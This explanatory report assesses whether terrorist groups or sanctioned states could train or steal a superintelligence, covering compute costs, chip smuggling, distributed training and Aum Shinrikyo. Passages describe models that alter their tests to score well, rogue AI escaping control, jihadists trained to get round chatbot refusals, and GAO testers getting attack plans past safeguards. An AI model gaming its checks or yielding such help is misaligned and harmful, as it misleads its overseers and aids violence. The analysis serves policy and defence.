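# Could a terrorist group or rogue state build a malicious superintelligence, and would stronger state-backed systems contain it?

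## Who would build it, what it would be, and what containing it means

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from science and programming to planning and persuasion. A *malicious superintelligence* would be one whose controllers use it to cause mass harm. Nobody has built either, but security analysts worry that a terrorist group or a government under sanctions might get hold of such a system without being among the few companies and states that lead the field. They also worry that the leaders' stronger systems might not stop it.

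*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, uses nearly the same definition. Superintelligence defined this way is well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The same paper says superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, but hardly anyone claims that superintelligence has. Officials have begun to use the word loosely, though. In a joint statement of December 2026, quoted in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, US security agencies wrote of "the rapid evolution of SI"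 in a warning about present-day models. OpenAI's leaders still wrote of superintelligence as something to come in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month, in *AI #195*, that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

The leading models already do long pieces of skilled work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Two organisations checked its 17 million lines by computer and certified it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Alpöge steered the work, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in IBTimes Australia's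 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that no human yet fully understands the result. The figures for software and hacking are mostly the vendors' own. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest public model scored 69.9% on a software-engineering test, and that a sister model with fewer safeguards found 10.2% more known security flaws than an earlier model. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

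### Malice, loss of control and ordinary misuse

People tend to use one name for three different threats. A malicious superintelligence does what its owners want, which is to cause a catastrophe. A *rogue AI* acts outside the control of its developer or operator, whatever the developer intended, and its builders may be as horrified as everyone else. The third threat is the misuse of a weaker model, which helps people with a plot they still carry out largely themselves. A group that asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, for example, still has to find the materials, run a laboratory and avoid arrest.

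Misuse is the only one of the three that anyone can study today. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, saw early signs that AI was making potent threats cheaper to develop. They did not think it yet let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but they noted that this might reflect only the technology of the time. Models have improved since then.

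Hendrycks and colleagues use a different classification, with three kinds of loss of control: the gradual handover of decisions to machines that society can no longer do without, an accident in fast automated research, and the deliberate release of a harmful AI. The grouping makes sense because in each case nobody may be able to call the system back. An early example of the deliberate kind was ChaosGPT, an AI agent that its user instructed to cause harm but that achieved nothing.

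Containment, however, depends heavily on whether someone still controls the AI. A government can threaten an owner, bargain with him or bomb his data centre. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI trying to preserve itself would do so.

The cases can also turn into one another. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people hand AI research over to AIs at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". If they are right, a malicious project in a hurry could easily end up producing a rogue AI that harms its makers first. That risk would be a strong reason to hold back for a dictator who wants to extort concessions, but not for someone who wants everybody dead, because indiscriminate destruction does not require control.

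### The actors and what they want

"Rogue state" is a political label, not a legal one. Here it means a government under sanctions for defying arms-control rules, and North Korea is the standard example. The main candidates to build a malicious superintelligence have very different resources.

| Actor | Money | Territory | Skills | Usual aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | Small next to an AI company's budget | None, or land under attack | Few specialists, whom it must recruit in secret | Political change; in rare cases the end of the world |
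| Criminal network | Sometimes large, but hard to spend openly | None of its own; shelters in lenient countries | Good hackers, few people who can build models | Profit |
| Sanctioned state | A national budget, topped up by theft | Full control within its borders, under foreign surveillance | State-trained hackers and weapons scientists with little access to foreign colleagues | Survival of the regime |
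| Wealthy state without a leading laboratory | Very large, and legal to spend | Land, electricity and data centres | Can hire abroad | Security, status, independence from suppliers |

Most of these actors have no use for total destruction. A terrorist group with a political programme kills to influence an audience, and it usually hopes to govern its followers one day. A criminal network needs a working economy, because ransom money is worthless if the banks collapse.

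The exceptions are people who regard the end of the world as a good thing, or as a trial that only they will survive. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, preached a coming apocalypse. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,000 injured, and treat the cult as the model of a group that could do far worse with advice from AI. A few other people want humanity gone for the sake of other species, or to end suffering. The rarity of all these people is some comfort if a plot needs thousands of participants, but less if one person with a copied file can start a malicious AI.

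A sanctioned state is nearly the opposite case, with far more means and an interest in surviving. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays that argues for a forecast more than it reports evidence, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that rogue states could use superintelligence to threaten annihilation. His main example is North Korea, which the US government assesses has a national programme for offensive bioweapons but only "limited ability" to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner asks what would happen if millions of AI scientists removed that limit, and imagines the regime holding other countries hostage. To do so, the regime would have to make demands and reveal at least part of what it held. It would also want to survive to see those demands met, so it would gain more from the threat than from carrying it out.

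That calculation could change if a regime expects to fall anyway and has little left to protect, or if a government believes that nobody could trace an attack back to it. Generous and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because AI could help produce weapons that are hard to trace, such as a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, or help hide the evidence with disinformation.

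An adversary's aims matter for policy because Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposals on a division between two kinds of adversary. They argue that great powers can restrain one another's *intent* through mutual threats of sabotage, but that rogue actors are too unpredictable for this, so states must limit rogue actors' *capabilities*. The division fits an apocalyptic cult well, but it fits North Korea less well, because the regime defies international rules and steals billions of dollars in cryptocurrency yet has strong reason to fear retaliation. Deterrence and limits on capabilities can both have some effect on a regime like that.

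Of the actors in the table, the wealthy state is the best placed to own a superintelligence and perhaps the least inclined to use one for mass harm. The danger it adds is mostly indirect. It could guard its copy badly, or a worse government could replace the one that bought the system.

### What it takes to make a model, and to run one

A language model with one billion adjustable numbers, called *weights*, is small enough to fit on a phone. At two bytes each, the weights fill a two-gigabyte file, about the size of a downloaded film.

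*Training* is the computation that sets the weights. The computer runs through a huge body of text, has the model predict each next fragment, and shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the prediction better. Engineers call the fragments tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one) and count the work in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per weight per token. With 20 billion tokens of text, the sum is

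6 × 1 billion weights × 20 billion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

An H100, the Nvidia chip analysts often use as a unit of computing power, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second on such work, so one chip would need about three and a half days.

Running the finished model is called *inference*. It uses roughly two FLOP per weight per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹² FLOP. The training run used as much arithmetic as 120 million such answers.

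Someone who copies the two-gigabyte file doesn't need the computation to train the model, only the computation to run it. That person can also train the model a little further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The same arithmetic applies to the leading models, which involve many more weights, tokens and chips. The extra computation makes them more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power spent on a model and its scores on standard tests.

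Inference becomes expensive again when the owner wants to run many copies of the model at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would equal a million researchers. A thief with the same weights and a hundredth of the chips would have the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. That is still more than any terrorist group has employed, but the weights alone would not make the thief as capable as the original owner.

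### Three routes in, four ways to hold the line

One way for an outsider to get a superintelligence is to train one, which means paying for all the chips, electricity and skilled people required. Another is to obtain a model that someone else has trained, through open release, copying or theft. Aschenbrenner fears North Korea and Iran because he expects them to steal the model weights unless AI companies improve their security.

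The third way is to start with a weaker AI and let it do the research. An AI good enough to improve AI could design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. A runaway version of this is usually called an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues reckon that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner describes how a thief might steal a copy of an automated AI researcher, take less care than its makers, and overtake them. But he has China in mind, which he expects to build enormous data centres. AI researchers, human or automated, have to test their ideas by training models, and a group with a rented room and a few dozen chips would get through its experiments very slowly. Both works contain arguments about how much computing power such research would need, but little measurement.

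*Containment* means keeping a hostile AI from causing catastrophe. (Some engineers use the word more narrowly, for sealing an AI inside a computer from which it cannot reach the outside world.) People who say that a malicious superintelligence could be contained may have any of four things in mind:

- **Prevent** it: keep the system from coming into hostile hands at all, by controlling the sale of chips and guarding the weights of strong models.
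- **Disrupt** it: break up a project already under way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that runs from spying, through tampering with training data and attacks on cooling or power supplies, to missiles. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.
- **Defend** against it: let the attack come and blunt it, with repaired software, medical countermeasures and stockpiles.
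- **Deter** its owners: convince them that an attack would cost them more than they could gain.

All of this has broad precedents. Generous and colleagues recall that the nuclear age produced treaties and export controls for prevention, arsenals for deterrence, and missile interceptors, bunkers and even the US interstate highways for defence.

The four do not work against the same actors, however. Deterrence may restrain a regime that wants to survive, but it has almost no effect on a cult that welcomes the end of the world. Disruption works on anyone, if somebody finds the project in time. Defence doesn't require knowing who the attacker is, but it has to be in place beforehand, and Generous and colleagues note that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive.

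Successful prevention would make the other three unnecessary. Generous and colleagues think it is currently impossible to keep people from the knowledge that AI makes available, because safeguards on models are brittle, freely downloadable models are not far behind the best, and no country controls what another releases. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful because they focus on AI chips, which are physical objects and so harder to move than ideas or files. Only a few companies make these chips, and somebody has to ship, house and power them.

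## Training a frontier model from scratch: chips, money and power

The number of chips an outsider would have to ship, house and power depends on the model it wants, and nobody knows how much computation training a superintelligence would take. The best available yardstick is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run with a public estimate. That is about four million times the computation needed for the phone-sized model described earlier.

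Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, and newer models have overtaken it. A superintelligence would probably cost more to train than Grok 4 unless someone finds a much more efficient method, so the figures below are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of its cost.

### What a large run consumes

During training, thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Each group of chips takes a share of the current batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then exchange results and all make the same change before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, went through about 235,000 of these rounds. Chips may have to update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*,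 and a chip does no work while it waits for the others. Developers have therefore usually put all the chips in one place and joined them with very fast cables.

The earlier figure for an H100, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, assumes that the chip reaches 40% of its speed on paper. At that rate, Grok 4's training needs

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds,

which is about 40,000 years for a single chip. More chips bring the time down in proportion, as long as the network keeps up.

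| H100 chips | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Average power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 40 years | 1.3 megawatts | $50 million |
| 10,000 | about 4 years | 13 megawatts | $500 million |
| 100,000 | about 145 days | 130 megawatts | $5 billion |

The power column follows the method that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. It starts from 700 watts for a chip at full load, doubles that for switches and other equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumes an average load of three-quarters of the maximum. The building costs are scaled from a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion for computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

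Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is 246 million chip-hours, which 100,000 H100s would supply in about 102 days. That implies xAI ran its chips at more than 40% of their peak performance, but the company's public statements are vague and neither number is exact. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million. It also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, apparently mostly from mobile gas turbines. A builder can evidently manage without a large grid connection if it can obtain the gas.

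The four-year run in the middle row of the table is a poor option even for a patient group, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed falls threefold or more each year. At a threefold rate, a group that waited a year before starting would finish in under two and a half years, including the wait, instead of four. A group that started at once would also have to replace broken machines and stay unnoticed for the whole four years.

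Data is less of an obstacle. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Anyone can collect much of that text from the web. Cleaning it well takes skill but saves computation. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4. It calls the two models' results on several tests comparable, though Olmo scored 78% on a mathematics competition for American school pupils and Grok 4 scored about 93%.

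No public estimate exists of the computation used to train the closed models of 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their models' size or training time. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, a leading training run in mid-2026 would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s two years. This is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

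### Who owns the chips, and who can make them

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to about 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's count from sales figures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also notes that most leading AI developers train on someone else's chips. OpenAI, for instance, rented the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

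A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be only 0.6% of the world's stock. The chips that the five giants don't own would fill about fifty such clusters, easily enough for a hostile project. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so each year the same amount of computing power is a smaller share of the total and fits into fewer machines. But a hostile project lacks a seller who would supply that many chips without asking who the buyer is.

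The split by country is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share nearer 5%, or 11.5% when measured by electricity, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. On any of these estimates, all other countries together have less than a quarter.

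Making chips is much harder than buying them. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* shows that TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the leading makers of the fast memory these chips need. Barnett observes that new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature.

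China is the best test of whether a determined state can do without these suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should produce the equivalent of 23 million, over 25 times as much. Even Huawei's
 output depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, it could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. US export controls also keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack circuits as densely as TSMC. If a country with China's industry and budget is this far behind, a smaller state under sanctions has almost no chance of making its own frontier chips this decade.

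A small state might be able to get its chips from China. An eighth of Huawei's chip output for 2026 would, on paper, match a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and a regime friendly with Beijing could in principle ask for that share. But the Chinese government would have to want a neighbour to have such a cluster, and China's own companies are short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI lists as the world's largest.

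### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times since, most notably with a plan to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Smugglers have meanwhile brought many chips into the country. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap fits with other evidence of smuggling.

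Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips have been smuggled into China in two ways. One adds up the chips that, according to prosecutors and journalists, left legal trade. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell. Together they suggest that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI allows for anything from a tenth to four-fifths of it being discovered.

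The biggest cases look like ordinary business on paper. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

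Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that US technology was reaching Russia as well as China. Based on the Supermicro figures, chips equal to 100,000 H100s would cost about $1.8 billion. Black-market prices can be twice the manufacturer's, which would bring the total to about $3.5 billion. A sanctioned state might raise that much, but very few terrorist groups could, and it does not include the cost of a building, a network or electricity.

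A hostile buyer would also struggle to get enough chips. Dealers in China can trade fairly openly because reselling restricted chips is legal there, and one of them said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A hostile buyer could probably get an order like that from a broker, but with 300 H100s it would need more than 130 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Larger orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million deal was big enough to trigger an inspection visit from Nvidia. The smugglers also supplied many different customers, whereas a single training run would need the chips under one owner and networked together.

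### Rented chips and other people's data centres

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, points out that tracking only where chips go is not enough, because a company can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them remotely.

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres and carry the results home. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company had earlier signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the Malaysian landlord then asked it to register a local company to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow such rentals if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the purpose is not banned.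 A terrorist group or the North Korean government would fail that check under its own name but might pass it through a shell company. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, point out that a computer's location does not necessarily show who is using it.

A small customer would be easy to miss. Renting 200 H100s for a month costs less than $300,000 at $2 per chip-hour and provides about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to alter an existing model, but only about 1/2,400 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Repeating that training run would take 100,000 chips for five months, at a cost of around $700 million. Few cloud providers could fill such an order, and those that could would have to turn away some of the richest companies in the world. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has computing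 power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for chips had risen by about 30% that year.

Groups and states that want to rent computing power should have more places to do so, because several countries outside the two leading powers have announced very large data centres. Europe 2031 lists plans for five gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, with sites of a gigawatt or more in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Some of these may never open. But a site like New Carlisle, which draws about 1.1 gigawatts, could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks, so computing power would no longer be the obstacle for a wealthy state that owned one.

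If a worse government later took over that state, the exporting country could stop sending new chips but could not easily recover the ones already installed. Those would keep working until they broke or someone cut the power.

### Many small sites instead of one

A group that cannot find 100,000 chips in one place might try to use smaller numbers in many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet.

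A company could spread a training run across many sites, but it would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites must take no more than a quarter of a second to exchange results after each batch, so the plan includes 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic line. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres. But each site would draw at least 300 megawatts, more than twice as much as the 100,000-chip cluster.

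Slow connections limit training over the internet. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, exchanging one round of changes to DeepSeek V3's weights would take about eight days, and the full training would take 5,000 years. Some methods reduce the amount of data sent. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging changes with the others, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. Other methods round off the numbers or send only the largest changes. All of these methods make training somewhat less efficient, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

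Epoch AI thinks that these techniques together could make very large training runs over the internet feasible. Finding enough chips is harder. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Templar, the biggest active network that Epoch AI found, would have needed nearly 18 years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training. The computation used in internet training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. It recruited those volunteers publicly, and a terrorist group could do the same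 only by lying about the project's purpose.

A more worrying option, between these two, is for a state to build 100 sites, each with 1,000 H100s and drawing about as much power as a small factory, and connect them with its own cables. A crude extrapolation of the published DiLoCo losses to 100 sites suggests that the run would need about two and a half times as much computation and take roughly a year instead of 145 days. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways someone could produce a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. Spreading out the chips would make the finished project harder to detect, but acquiring all 100,000 would be no easier.

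### DeepSeek and the six-million-dollar model

People who think a small budget is enough usually point to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report, the company wrote that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. V3 did about as well on many tests as American models whose makers had far more money.

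The figure is real, but it covers only the successful run: the main training, an extension to longer texts and the final tuning. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in the same report that it excludes their earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on their final runs.

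DeepSeek also had a wealthy owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the best then available, by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Because nanoseconds matter in trading, its engineers had spent years making large groups of chips work fast.

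DeepSeek published much of its method for V3, so a second team could skip many of the experiments and might repeat the result for closer to $5.6 million. But it would be paying for a model it could download for free, because DeepSeek also published the weights. V3 is also small compared with the leading models. It uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 150 times less than Grok 4.

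DeepSeek still needs good chips, even though it was the company most likely to show that clever engineering could make up for a shortage of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that switching to Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model.

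## Skills and organisation: what terrorist groups and North Korea have managed

An outsider with 100,000 chips would still need people who can train a model on them. DeepSeek's public technical reports describe the design of its models and many settings of the training runs. But engineers learn a good part of the job from runs that go wrong, and little of that is published, because companies keep it secret or nobody thought to write it down. Historians of science call this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*.

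### What a training team has to know

Keeping the chips running takes specialist skill. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that a training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Because the chips work in step, one broken chip can halt all the rest. Meta's engineers had software that saved the model's state, found the faulty machine and restarted the work, so the chips still spent over 90% of the time training. With 100,000 chips at the same failure rate per chip, something would break about every half hour, and a team without such software would get very little done.

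The training text needs as much attention as the machines. Engineers remove duplicates, spam and garbled pages, decide how much computer code to mix with the prose, and test each mixture by training small models on it. A mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one, so they must judge which results will hold at the larger size.

Leading models then go through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The hard part is writing problems and scoring rules that the model cannot cheat. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests may learn to alter the tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models still exploit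 such loopholes despite their developers' best efforts.

Sometimes a model stops improving during training. The cause may be a bad batch of text, a rounding error, a setting that is slightly too high, or a chip that produces wrong results without breaking down. Engineers have to find the cause while thousands of chips sit idle. Meta researchers reported in 2022 that hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months on a run with about 1,000 chips. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll back V3's main training run, but its engineers had years of practice with large clusters by then.

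DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 authors. Not all of them were essential, but the number gives a rough idea of how large a lean, experienced team is.

Most people with this experience work for a few companies. Scher and colleagues say that most frontier development happens in the United States and China. They expect that if both countries stopped, the next closest actor would catch up in "a couple of years", a gap that reflects chips and money as well as people. Their proposed treaty would ban dangerous AI research and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which would hardly be practical if the necessary skills were common.

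A wealthy state can hire such people openly, but a terrorist group would have to find them among its sympathisers or hide the project's purpose from employees who can read everything the model writes.

### Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories

There is no public record of a terrorist group trying to train a frontier model, so the best evidence on what one could achieve in secret comes from other technologies. Aum Shinrikyo had about as many advantages as such a group can expect. It had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to over a billion. It owned land, companies and laboratories, and its members included science graduates from leading universities. Japan recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax breaks and made the police reluctant to investigate it.

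Its biological programme failed anyway. Seiichi Endo, who led it, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. In 1990 his team tried to produce botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and sprayed what it made in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member even fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but did not get sick from it. In 1993 the cult released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building, but they were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

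The cult did better with chemistry. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in the subject, made sarin in a laboratory. Aum then built a plant to make it by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never worked as planned. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. The attack on the Tokyo underground nine months later was rushed because the leaders expected a police raid. The chemists had very little time to make the sarin, and it came out impure.

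*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and others for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with imprisoned members of the cult. Danzig and his colleagues concluded that the cult had found chemical weapons easier to master than biological ones, partly because the biological work depended more on tacit knowledge. They also found that Aum's strict hierarchy let its leader, Shoko Asahara, start and fund programmes at once, but distorted the work and the cult's judgement of how well it was going.

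Danzig and colleagues did not find the story reassuring, however, and compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. Aum kept trying through accidents and failures until something worked.

Training a model has some advantages over growing bacteria that would help a secret group. A failed run does not poison anyone. Engineers can see within hours whether the model's errors are falling, whereas Endo's team had trouble telling what was wrong with its product. Beginners can also practise on small models for very little money. But a frontier run needs far more equipment than Aum's laboratories did. Aum also had years with hardly any police attention, and a group buying thousands of chips could not count on that.

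Most terrorist groups are also much less like a research institute than Aum was. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that their members are not usually elite scientists or engineers, and that extensive experiments make it easier for intelligence services to infiltrate them. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A group with limited money has to compare any complicated AI project with weapons it already knows how to use.

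### Armed groups as customers

Terrorist groups have nevertheless started using AI models that other people trained. The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members for her report *God has helped us, and so will AI*. She conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

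Former members told her that both factions had set up special AI units. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, these units managed accounts and paid subscriptions for several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots directly, so they sent questions to the unit, which asked the AI and sent back the answers. In NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, one former commander described a unit of 23 people in a solar-powered room.

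The groups used AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. One former fighter recalled losing 60 of 200 men in an attack, and said the group had since learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday reports that the group's use of AI has so far been conventional.

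Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, brought laptops to the factions' camps and taught selected commanders how to question the chatbots and get round their refusals. One session had 30 to 50 participants. A group that needs visiting instructors to use a chatbot well would need far more help to build one.

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the 93-page report and found no forensic evidence or company records to back up the interviews. Juelich says she could not corroborate several claims, and that the interviews show only that former members believed AI had made them more effective. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, found the accounts consistent with his own work. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, he calls AI a "force multiplier"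 for what groups can already do and thinks it is less likely to lead to new types of attack.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether its own staff could get similar help. In spring 2026, investigators tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using two to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards on all four hindered the investigators at some point, but that they still got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After doing research and consulting experts, GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

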